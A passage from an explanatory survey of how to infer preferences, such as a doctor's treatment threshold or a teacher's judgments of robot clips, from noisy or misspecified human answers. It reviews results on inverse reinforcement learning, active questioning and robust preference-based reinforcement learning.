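| Answers | Typical 95% interval | Chance that the interval contains the true median |
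|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 to 0.55 | 71% |
| 500 | 0.32 to 0.43 | 0.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.36 to 0.39 | practically zero |

The steeper the response curve, the less harm the error does. At the true median, the error raises the chance of a yes from 0.5 to 0.6. The curve rises by 0.8 over the full range, so the point where it crosses 0.5 moves by 0.1/0.8, or 0.125. A single doctor who makes close-choice errors has a much steeper curve. If one in five of her noes came out as a yes, the crossing would move only from 10% to about 9.5%, and it would not move if her threshold were perfectly sharp.

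About half of the answers near 0.375 are yes, as the method predicts. The same would happen if no doctor made errors, one in five treated every patient, and the rest had thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, because the median threshold in that group is 0.375.

As before, asking about x = 0 can distinguish the two explanations if no doctor would knowingly treat a patient with no risk. Here 20% of those answers would be yes, so the questioner would search for the point where 60% say yes, which is the true median. But a search for the median soon moves away from extreme cases, so the questioner has to add them on purpose.

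Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem. It represents what a person wants as a reward function, which gives each outcome a score. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a method with the wrong model of behaviour still produces a well-defined reward function, but that function may not be the person's own.

### What behaviour alone can't show

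An observer cannot learn both a person's preferences and their errors from their answers without making assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, even for an observer who can predict everything the person will do.

One way to model a person is with a reward function and a "planner", which covers everything that turns goals into actions, including biases. Any reward function can fit any behaviour if the planner is chosen to match. The reward function and planner in each row below together predict every decision of a doctor who treats patients at 10% or above.

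| What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| To prevent harm, counting a missed heart attack as nine needless treatments | Picks the best option |
| To cause as much of that harm as possible | Picks the worst option for her own goal |
| Nothing | Treats at 10% or above regardless of her goals |
| To treat at 10% or above for its own sake | Picks the best option |

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a goal and a planner together. Running the planner on the goal produces the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The pairs in the last two rows need only slightly longer programs than the behaviour does, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. The second row differs from the first only by two reversed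 signs, so choosing the simplest explanation can't distinguish a doctor who wants to help from one who wants to harm.

The proof requires a programming language that can express these steps briefly, since someone could always invent a language in which the right answer happens to be short. The paper also conjectures but does not prove that the true explanation is more complex than the empty ones. It supports this by pointing to how detailed human biases are. For instance, an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The reversed signs don't depend on this conjecture, and they are enough to show that simplicity can't identify the true explanation.

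Earlier methods avoided the problem by assuming that the doctor is right more often than wrong. That assumption excludes the second row, but no set of answers could justify making it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises "normative assumptions". They note that people constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes and often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions. Asking the doctor what she wants doesn't remove the need for such assumptions, because her reply is also behaviour that someone has to interpret. The theorem doesn't establish how strong the assumptions must be. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the doctor follows the best rule available from a limited set, which is enough to identify a threshold in many cases.

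### Models that are nearly right

A questioner's model is usually roughly right, so it matters how much harm a small inaccuracy does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure the inaccuracy by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model gives every action its true probability and grows as the model's probabilities move away from the true ones.

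The discouraging result applies when people choose from a continuous scale. Hong and colleagues prove that for any set of observations and any divergence above zero, there is a possible person for whom the squared error in the inferred preferences is more than half its maximum. In a medical version of their example, a doctor chooses a dose between 0 and 1, and the questioner sees a single choice, a dose of 1. The doctor generally prefers low doses but has a strong quirk in favour of doses extremely close to 1. A questioner who doesn't know about the quirk concludes that she prefers high doses, even though the questioner's model of her is almost perfect outside that narrow range.

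The quirk has to affect exactly the actions the questioner observed, which the paper considers unlikely in practice. It also can't be hidden in a yes or no question, because a model that is nearly right about the query must be nearly right about the chance of a yes.

The encouraging result is a bound on the average squared error in the inferred preferences:

average squared error ≤ (2/k) × average divergence.

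This result holds if the model and the person's real behaviour are both "strongly log-concave", meaning that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the preferences, curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. An action that becomes less likely as a preference strengthens can then never become more likely again as it strengthens further. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation task that breaks this condition, because going up is the best move when the reward at stake is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. In their experiments, including one based on ten people's play in a video game, errors still shrank steadily as the model improved.

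The bound is of little use for threshold questions. If a doctor has a sharp threshold and random flips, the probability of her answer jumps at c instead of bending, so the condition fails, even though a wrong flip rate doesn't move the crossing. If she follows the logistic curve, the bend almost vanishes a few points away from the threshold, so when c could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, k is close to zero and the bound allows almost any error. The slope of the response curve is a better guide to the damage from assuming the wrong kind of error.

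### Which mismatches are tolerable

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which mismatches between the assumed and actual models of behaviour leave the conclusions unchanged. They check whether the inferred reward function gives the same ranking of all possible courses of action as the true one, or at least the same best course. The table covers the three most common models of behaviour.

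| Assumed model | What it tolerates |
|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | No mismatch at all |
| Boltzmann rationality: better actions are more likely, as on the logistic curve | A wrong β. If only the best course of action matters, anyone who is most likely to take the best action |
| Maximum causal entropy: the person trades reward against keeping their actions varied | A wrong weight on variety |

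The Boltzmann row shows why the doctor's unequal flip rates did no harm. All that mattered was that her correct answer was always more likely than her wrong one.

None of the three models is robust to even a small error in the discount factor, which measures how much a person values a reward one step later compared with one now. Suppose someone's goals include a penalty of 900 today and a benefit of 1,000 tomorrow. At a discount factor of 0.9 these cancel out and don't affect the person's behaviour. At 0.91 the pair is worth 10, which may outweigh everything else they care about. A method that assumes 0.9 for a person whose factor is 0.91 can therefore miss what matters most to them or infer a preference they don't have. The models are just as sensitive to errors about how actions lead to outcomes.

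The 2022 analysis counts a reward function as either right or wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the inferred and true reward functions rank everything identically. If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the error can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, a level at which the two functions are almost unrelated.

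They also prove that a model withstands small changes in behaviour only if very different preferences always produce clearly different behaviour. No model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward function meets this condition. For example, two people with opposite preferences may both care so little that they act almost at random, one choosing an option 50.1% of the time and the other 49.9%. A tiny error in the observed frequencies can then reverse the conclusion about which option each person prefers.

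Skalse and Abate's two papers seem to disagree with the paper by Hong and colleagues, partly because they measure errors differently. Hong and colleagues use the numerical distance between two sets of reward parameters. Skalse and Abate object that two reward functions can be numerically close but rank every option in opposite orders, or be far apart but rank them identically. This objection is weaker for a single threshold, because a small error in c changes the decision for only a narrow range of patients.

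The negative theorems also concern sequences of decisions, with reward functions that could take almost any form. A question about one patient concerns a single decision, so it involves no discounting. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their negative results may not hold if the questioner can restrict the possible reward functions, and a threshold rule leaves only the threshold unknown. Errors in the risk estimates still shift the inferred threshold, but only by about the size of those errors.

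### Weaker assumptions and better evidence

One response is to look for the weakest assumption that still identifies the preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) does this for someone who is still finding out how to get what they want, such as a new doctor. Assuming only that the learner has "no regret", meaning that their average results approach the best possible, is not enough, because such a learner may never reveal how they rank the options they have given up. If the learner is Boltzmann-rational, the paper can bound the error in every part of the reward function, depending on how often the learner visits each situation. But the paper notes that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would already have to know the value of every action.

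Another response is to collect a second kind of evidence, such as how long people take to answer. People tend to answer quickly when one option is clearly better and slowly when the options are close. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes earlier work showing that a questioner who also records response times can learn preferences under weaker assumptions about noise than choices alone require. For example, if a doctor answers yes to the same query 60% of the time, the speed of her answers may help to show whether the choice was close or she was sometimes pressing the wrong key. The questioner also needs a model of response times, because a slow answer may just mean that someone interrupted her.

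A questioner can also learn the pattern of errors from data. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model to infer goals from behaviour and shows that the model can learn the best possible inference for quite general kinds of behaviour. A hospital could try something similar by asking doctors to apply an assigned threshold of 30% and recording their answers. If doctors said yes in a fifth of the cases where the threshold required a no, the questioner would see this and could correct for it.

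This method replaces an assumption about the errors with one about the training data. It needs examples from people who err in the same way as the respondent, but doctors may apply an assigned threshold more carefully than their own. The effort may still be worthwhile, because in the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), a wrong model of the person did far more harm than the irrationality.

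### Answers meant to steer the questions

Adaptive questioning gives respondents a reason to mislead, because each answer affects which questions come next. In *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, Echenique and Prasad (2019) study this problem in economic experiments, where participants' pay depends on their choices and participants usually know how the experiment works.

In one of their examples, an experimenter wants to know how likely Bob thinks each of two events is. In each of two rounds, Bob has a budget of 1 to spend on tickets, and a ticket pays 1 if its event happens. Both kinds of ticket cost 1 in the first round. For the second round, the experimenter raises the price of the kind Bob bought to 4/3 and lowers the price of the other kind to 2/3. At the end, one round chosen at random pays out. Suppose Bob thinks event 1 has a 30% chance and event 2 a 70% chance.

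| First purchase | Second purchase | Bob's expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Event 2 (honest) | 0.75 tickets for event 2 | 0.61 |
| Event 1 (dishonest) | 1.5 tickets for event 2 | 0.675 |

Bob does better by lying in the first round. An experimenter who assumes his choices are truthful concludes that Bob gives event 1 a chance of between 50% and 67%. A flip rate can't describe this error, because Bob would make it every time the experiment restarted, and its direction depends on the questions he expects to follow.

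An experimenter can sometimes infer a participant's true preference from a dishonest answer. In a common test of attitudes to risk, a participant chooses between a lottery and a sure payment that gradually rises. If the questions stop when the participant takes the payment, the participant has a reason to hold out for too long, because the next offer will be higher. Someone who values the lottery more also holds out for longer, so an experimenter who can predict this behaviour can recover the true value. But the prediction relies on a model of behaviour that could be wrong.

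Removing the motive to lie is safer. Echenique and Prasad show that a participant has no reason to lie during a bisection search if the payment depends only on the final decision, in a suitable way. The number of questions still grows only with log(1/ε). For beliefs about several events, they give a method that limits the possible gain from lying and needs only slightly more questions than the fastest methods that ignore lying. For preferences in general, their guarantee can require exponentially many questions.

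These solutions work because the experimenter controls what the participant stands to gain. A doctor who wants her hospital to adopt a particular threshold cares about the outcome itself, and a small payment for her last answer is unlikely to change that.

### Limiting only the number of errors

Agnostic active learning assumes only that some rule of the chosen type, such as a threshold, disagrees with the answers on at most a share η of cases. The errors can take any form, whether random, persistent or deliberately placed to do the most harm.

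A fixed sequence of queries is dangerous under these conditions. Suppose a doctor answers correctly except at exactly 50%, where she takes "a 50% chance" to mean that nobody knows, and says no. She errs on only one percentage in a hundred, but a bisection search starts there, and repeating the question gets the same wrong answer. The algorithm in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) instead picks each query at random from a set of informative ones. It also lowers a rule's weight by only about 1% when the rule disagrees with an answer. The earlier Bayesian search, at r = 0.2, lowers it by 75% relative to the other rules.

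Price and Zhou look for a rule whose disagreement with the answers exceeds η by at most ε. If patients' risks are spread evenly and ε is several times as large as η, the number of queries needed to find a threshold grows only a little faster than log(1/ε). Greater accuracy takes many more queries. A known lower bound on the number, which they restate, grows with η²/ε², so halving ε quadruples the bound.

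Even unlimited queries cannot eliminate all error. Suppose a doctor says no to every patient below 15% and yes to the rest. If her answers may be wrong for 5% of cases, her true threshold could be 10%, with wrong answers between 10% and 15%, or 20%, with wrong answers between 15% and 20%. Asking her more questions would not reveal which threshold is correct.

The method is also designed to find the rule that best fits the answers, which may not be the one the questioner wants. In the group where a fifth of the noes came out as yeses, a threshold of 0.375 disagrees with 28.75% of the answers and the true median of 0.5 disagrees with 30%, so with enough queries an agnostic method would choose 0.375 too.

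## Testing a procedure on simulated respondents

Before questioning real doctors, a questioner can test the procedure on simulated ones to find out how much a wrong assumption would affect the results. The questioner gives each simulated doctor a true preference, such as a threshold of 10%, and a rule for making errors. The procedure receives only the answers, and the questioner then compares its estimate with the true preference. This comparison is impossible with real doctors because their true preferences are unknown.

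### Designing the test

The test should include some error rules that the procedure doesn't assume. The table shows how the search designed for random flips does on three doctors whose threshold is 10%. The search has seven steps, each with a vote that ends when one answer leads by four.

| How the doctor errs | Average queries | Searches that end more than 1.5 points from the threshold |
|---|---|---|
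| Each answer flips with probability 0.2 | 46 | 1.5% |
| Errors are more likely on close choices (the logistic curve with β = 10) | 52 | less than 0.1% |
| Each query has a 20% chance of a wrong answer, which comes back every time | 28 | 63% |

During the search, the third doctor looks like the best respondent of the three. Every vote is unanimous, so the search ends soonest. The tester can detect the failure only by comparing the result with the true threshold. This search is simple enough to analyze by calculation, but most procedures need many simulated runs.

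Researchers usually compare a procedure with one that asks the same number of randomly chosen questions and analyses the answers in the same way, so that any difference in results comes from the choice of questions. Random questioning is a strong baseline because an early wrong answer can't affect which questions come later.

Testers generally use two scores. The first is the share of held-out choices (those not used in the questioning) that the estimate predicts correctly. The second is the distance between the estimated and the true preference. An estimate can do well on the first and badly on the second. Suppose the true threshold is 10% and the estimate is 20%, but only 1% of the held-out patients have risks between those values. The estimate then predicts the right choice for 99% of patients, although it implies that a missed heart attack is as bad as four needless treatments instead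 of nine. This error may not matter for a decision aid used in the same hospital, but it would in a hospital with more patients in that range.

In a simulation, the tester can also score predictions against the doctor's true preferences instead of additional noisy answers. With a flip rate of 0.2, even a perfect estimate would match only 80% of those answers.

The number of simulated respondents also limits how small a difference between methods a test can detect. If accuracy varies between respondents with a standard deviation of five percentage points, and each method is tested on a separate group of 50, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of one point. A gap of less than about two points could then be due to chance.

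### Fifty simulated respondents per setting

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, ran such tests for moral choices, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each simulated respondent scored each patient by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results, then chose the patient with the higher score. Patients had 3–15 features, usually with values from 1 to 10, and the weights were random numbers between −1 and 1.

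After 5–50 comparisons, the researchers fitted a linear model to the answers. They scored it on 1,000 held-out comparisons and on the distance between the estimated and true weights, after scaling both sets of weights to the same length. Each setting had 50 respondents. The two scores showed similar trends.

They compared random questions with two adaptive methods, each of which picked its next question from 1,000 candidates. One method asks the question that its current estimate considers most nearly tied. The other is Bayesian and picks the question whose answer should reveal the most about the weights, which it calculates as

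H(chance of a yes, averaged over the plausible weights) − average of H(chance of a yes for each set of weights).

H is the entropy used earlier for random flips. Suppose two sets of weights are equally plausible. If both imply a 50% chance of a yes, the answer gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits of information about which set is right. If one implies 95% and the other 5%, the answer gives 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. The Bayesian method therefore avoids comparisons that are close whatever the weights are, while the nearest-tie method may select them.

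| What goes wrong | Bayesian method, compared with random questions | Nearest-tie method, compared with random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | better | better |
| Preferences change, 5 features | often better again soon after the change | slower to recover |
| Preferences change after 20 or 30 comparisons, 10 features | often similar or worse | often similar or worse |
| The respondent uses if-then rules | slightly better with many features, similar or worse with few | similar or worse with few features |
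| The questioner lacks many of the features | little difference | little difference |
| Noise is added to each answer | better, even with a lot of noise | better only with little noise |
| The weights are redrawn for each answer | little difference unless the noise is small | little difference unless the noise is small |

#### Preferences that change

In some tests, each respondent's preferences changed once, after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. Some respondents kept only their most important feature or a random one, some went from using one feature to using all of them, and some switched to unrelated weights. With five features and an early change, the Bayesian method overtook random questions within ten comparisons after respondents narrowed down to their most important feature, and within 20 after they switched to unrelated weights. Both adaptive methods stayed ahead of random questions when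 the change was milder and respondents kept their four most important features.

Answers from before the change make every method less accurate, because they reflect weights the respondent no longer has. With adaptive questioning, they also affect which questions come next. Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring some early answers or giving more weight to recent ones. That helps only if the questioner has reason to expect a change. If the respondent's preferences are stable, ignoring the first 20 of 50 answers wastes 40% of the data.

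#### The wrong model and missing features

The linear model was wrong for respondents who used if-then rules, such as giving patients above a certain age a fixed bonus, and for those who combined features, such as caring more about a patient's dependents if the patient was young. When there were few such combinations relative to the number of features, adaptive questions still gave better predictions than random ones after 30 comparisons. Accuracy fell as the number of combinations grew, because the method could at best find the closest linear model.

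Missing features had a similar effect. Here the respondent knows something that the questioner doesn't, so an adaptive method can choose a question because it looks informative on the recorded features, even though the answer depends on a feature that nobody recorded.

### Noisy answers and shifting weights

The last two rows of the table gave different results, although they look similar. With noise added to each answer, the respondent correctly works out the difference between the patients' scores, but a random amount with standard deviation σ is added to it. At σ = 2, the Bayesian method beat random questions after as few as 20 comparisons. With redrawn weights, the respondent draws new weights around their usual ones before each answer. In this case, the Bayesian method lost most of its advantage, and all three methods had difficulty once σ was above 1. Keswani and colleagues report the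 difference without explaining it, but the formulas suggest two reasons.

The Bayesian method assumes added noise of a fixed size and models the chance of a yes as a smooth function of the difference in score. It can therefore get more reliable answers by choosing patients who differ a lot. This does not work when the weights are redrawn, because the noise then grows with the difference between the patients.

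In the running example, a doctor normally minds a missed heart attack nine times as much as a needless treatment. Protocol A misses one fewer heart attack than protocol B but gives ten more needless treatments, so she should prefer B by one unit. In the table, the added noise has a standard deviation of two units, and the redrawn ratio has a mean of nine and a standard deviation of two.

| What A changes compared with B | Chance of a wrong answer, added noise | Chance of a wrong answer, redrawn ratio |
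|---|---|---|
| 1 fewer missed heart attack, 10 more needless treatments | 31% | 31% |
| 10 fewer missed heart attacks, 100 more needless treatments | almost 0 | 31% |

Multiplying all the differences by ten raises a preference of one unit to ten units, far more than the added noise. But if her ratio is 11 when she answers, she prefers A in both rows. A Bayesian method that assumes added noise would treat her answer to the larger comparison as nearly certain, and would be wrong almost a third of the time. The questioner can also use this to tell the two kinds of noise apart in a real respondent, by repeating a comparison with all the differences scaled up. If the answers become steadier, the noise is probably the added kind.

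The other reason is that the same σ produces different amounts of noise in the two methods. For each feature, the difference between two random patients in the study has a standard deviation of about 4.1, so redrawing the weights produces noise of about 4.1 × σ in the comparison, while adding noise to the answer produces σ. With five features and σ = 2, added noise reverses roughly 12% of answers to random comparisons and redrawn weights reverse roughly 32%. Redrawn weights would reverse 12% if σ were about 0.5. Some of the contrast in the results may come from this difference in scale, and a fairer test would match the two kinds of noise by how many answers they reverse.

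### Artificial teachers for robots

Researchers who train robots from human judgments use the same kind of test. The respondent, called a teacher, compares two short clips of a simulated robot. The researchers fit a reward model, a program that scores behaviour, to the teacher's answers, and the robot learns to behave in ways that score highly. They then evaluate the robot's behaviour with the true reward function that generated the answers. Errors can build up because later questions use clips of the robot's new behaviour.

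Much of this work has used the artificial teachers from B-Pref, a benchmark that Kimin Lee and colleagues published in 2021. One teacher is always right. The others skip a question when both clips are poor, call a tie when the clips are about equally good, give too much weight to the end of a clip, or flip the correct answer with a fixed probability. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) report in *RIME* that the teacher that flips answers did the most harm in B-Pref, and that a 10% error rate was enough to damage performance badly.

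Cheng and colleagues designed their method, RIME, mainly for that teacher. It compares each answer with the reward model's prediction and drops answers to which the model gives too low a probability. The cutoff is loose at first and becomes stricter as training goes on. If the model gives an answer a probability below one in a thousand, RIME reverses the answer and uses it. This filtering requires a fairly accurate model, so RIME also trains the model in advance on a substitute reward for exploring.

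When 30% of answers were flipped, a simulated walker trained with RIME scored 741 out of a possible 1,000, compared with 431 for PEBBLE, the standard method on which RIME builds. In a button-pressing task, RIME succeeded 80% of the time and PEBBLE 22%. RIME still needed many answers despite its filtering, and its walker scored only 493 when trained on 500 comparisons instead of 1,000.

Cheng and colleagues also had five students with no background in robotics teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 100 comparisons per training run. Nearly 40% of the students' answers disagreed with a reward function written by experts, more than the highest error rate in the simulations. The robot still learned to do several backflips in a row with RIME, which did much better than PEBBLE. Some of the disagreements may not have been errors, because the students could have had a different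 idea of a good backflip. Cheng and colleagues say the difference between human noise and B-Pref's noise needs more study.

### Allowing for a fixed number of errors

RIME has to identify which answers are wrong. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* by allowing for a fixed number of errors, as Chen and Wong do for choices among items. They collect answers in batches of ten and keep every reward function that matches enough of each batch, which means at least eight answers if the questioner allows for 20% errors. The true reward function therefore passes any batch with at most two errors, whatever caused them.

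To choose questions, the method keeps a sample of 16 reward functions that have not yet been ruled out. It uses a pair of clips as a question only if at least five of the 16 rank the two clips differently from the rest.

The table shows results on three simulated tasks, as a percentage of the score achieved with the true reward. The baseline fits a Bradley–Terry model and has no special protection against errors.

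| Task | Baseline, no errors | Batch cutting, no errors | Baseline, 30% errors | Batch cutting, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 96% | 93% | 29% | 75% |
| Walking | 94% | 97% | 59% | 88% |
| Standing up | 51% | 64% | 33% | 51% |

The test favoured the method because Xie and colleagues set the allowance to the true error rate. They also introduced the errors by flipping a random selection of answers within each batch, which spread the errors evenly across batches. If each answer flipped independently with probability 0.2, 32% of batches would contain more than two errors, and any such batch would eliminate the true reward function. The walking task used 120 batches when there were errors. To be 95% sure that none of them exceeded the allowance, the questioner would have to allow seven errors in each batch of ten, which would eliminate almost no reward functions.

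The result can still be good without the guarantee, since a reward function close to the true one may survive and work nearly as well. On the walking task with 20% errors, allowing for 30% made little difference, while allowing for none made the results much worse. As with the flip rate in a threshold search, it seems safer to assume too many errors than too few.

### Errors that depend on the question

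RIME's results with flipped answers don't fully generalize to other kinds of error. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tests RIME with teachers whose errors depend on what is in the clips. Some teachers confuse similar clips, and some are misled when one robot uses much more force than the other. Others answer wrongly on the questions where the reward model's predictions are least certain, and some combine these faults.

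Errors are likely to cause trouble on questions where the model's predictions are uncertain. If the model gives both clips an even chance, it assigns the same probability to a right answer and a wrong one, so no filter based on its predictions can separate them. A random flip on an easy question is easier to detect because it contradicts a confident prediction.

The table gives some of the scores for robots trained with RIME.

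| Robot and error rate | Random flips | Errors where the model is unsure | Errors on similar clips | Errors caused by differences in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, 30% | 473 | 182 | 381 | 440 |
| Cheetah, 40% | 309 | 2 | 270 | 114 |
| Walker, 30% | 363 | 498 | 517 | 625 |
| Walker, 40% | 120 | 113 | 360 | 271 |

The cheetah robot learned almost nothing when 40% of the answers were wrong and the errors were concentrated where the model was unsure. But for the walker, most of the patterned errors did less harm than random flips. Errors on similar clips may be less harmful because the clips usually deserve similar scores, so it matters less which one the teacher prefers. Close-choice errors did little damage to a bisection search for the same reason.

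Across three robots and eight kinds of patterned error, RIME did worse with patterned errors than with random flips in 83% of cases at an error rate of 10%, 46% at 20%, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. These percentages are uncertain because each average comes from five runs that often differed widely, and because all eight kinds of error for a robot are compared with the same five random-flip runs. If those five runs happened to go well, all eight kinds of error would look worse than random flips.

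Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that have no filter. RIME came first in about 6% of cases for the cheetah, 37% for the walker and 44% for a four-legged robot. A method picked at random from the four would come first in 25% of cases, so the filter clearly hurt performance only for the cheetah.

They then tried AI models that judge images as teachers. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the smallest model was wrong on 46% of comparisons, but the system still learned fairly well because the errors came mostly when the two images were alike. When answers were instead flipped at random at the same rate, the system failed completely. A tester could not have predicted this difference from the error rate alone.

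Errors are easier to deal with when their pattern is known. Li and colleagues supplied the method with the error rate and the fact that errors were more common on similar clips. The method could then drop the most suspect comparisons, and it consistently beat ordinary RIME on the walker. A questioner would first have to measure the error pattern in the people who will answer.

### Learning which experts to trust

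When several experts each answer many questions, researchers can use the answers to estimate who is reliable. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) give each expert k a trust value α_k between −1 and 1 and learn it together with the reward. The chance that an expert prefers the better of two clips follows the logistic curve, with α_k in place of β.

An expert with positive trust tends to prefer the better clip, and one with zero trust answers at random. An expert with negative trust tends to prefer the worse clip, so the method reverses their answers. A consistently wrong expert can therefore be more useful than a random one. In one comparison using 500 answers, with two reliable experts and two random ones, a simulated walker scored 533 when a fifth expert was consistently wrong and 263 when the fifth was also random.

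This model has the same ambiguity as the reversed doctor example in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Reversing the reward and every expert's trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the answers can't be used to tell which version is right. Hosseini and colleagues let the majority decide. At the start, every expert has equal trust and the reward model scores all clips the same, so the first update follows whichever side has more experts. The table shows how often the procedure found the right version in 200 simulated runs.

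| Experts | All clips start equal | Random initial scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 consistently wrong | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 consistently wrong | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten experts, the method succeeded in about 99% of runs when the reliable experts outnumbered the consistently wrong ones, and it failed when the reliable experts were outnumbered. An expert who was only sometimes perverse got a trust value near or slightly above zero, so the method mostly ignored that expert's answers instead of reversing them.

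The advantage over other methods was large in the robot tests. When one of four experts was consistently wrong, a robot arm learned to sweep an object into place and succeeded in about 85% of attempts. RIME reached about half that rate, and PEBBLE stayed close to zero. But RIME wasn't designed for consistently wrong experts and doesn't use information about who gave each answer.

The simulated experts all had either the same goal or its exact opposite, but real experts may want different things. If three doctors prefer one chatbot response and a fourth consistently prefers another, the method can give the fourth doctor negative trust and count the reversed answers as further support for the majority, which would make the data look unanimous. Hosseini and colleagues warn that this could override legitimate minority views, and that reversing answers makes sense only when the experts share an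 underlying objective.

### The human data that would check a simulation

Simulated respondents make only the errors that their designer thought of. None of those described here misunderstood the question, and none varied their answers on purpose, as most of Agranov and Ortoleva's participants did. Each also had a definite true preference at every moment, while a real person may still be forming one.

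A simulation can also miss how the questions affect the respondents. In the tests by Keswani and colleagues, simulated respondents changed their preferences at a set time, whatever they had been asked. Adaptive methods tend to ask many difficult questions in a row, which could tire people or push them towards a shortcut sooner than random questions would. If so, these tests make adaptive questioning look better than it is.

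Keswani and colleagues say the most helpful data would be answers from people who respond to both adaptively chosen and random comparisons. A hospital could randomly assign each emergency doctor to one kind of questioning, then give all the doctors the same held-out cases. It should repeat some of those cases, because no method can be expected to predict a doctor's answers much more accurately than the doctor repeats them. If prediction accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points across doctors, the study would need about 63 doctors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between the groups.

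Testers can start more cheaply with existing records of people's answers. The kidney studies, for instance, show how often people contradict themselves and on which comparisons, so a tester can give simulated respondents realistic errors. The tester can also run a method on real answers by restricting it to questions a person has already answered, but this can't show how the person would have reacted to a different series of questions.

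Held-out answers don't show how far an estimate is from a real doctor's true preference. To test that, the hospital could again assign doctors a threshold, this time to check whether the procedure recovers it.

For robots, Li and colleagues plan to study how often non-experts make the errors they simulated. Having several people compare the same clips more than once would show whether their errors cluster on similar clips. To check learned trust values, researchers would also need to record who gave each answer and ask people why they disagreed, because someone trying to mislead the system can give the same answers as someone who sincerely wants the opposite of what others want.
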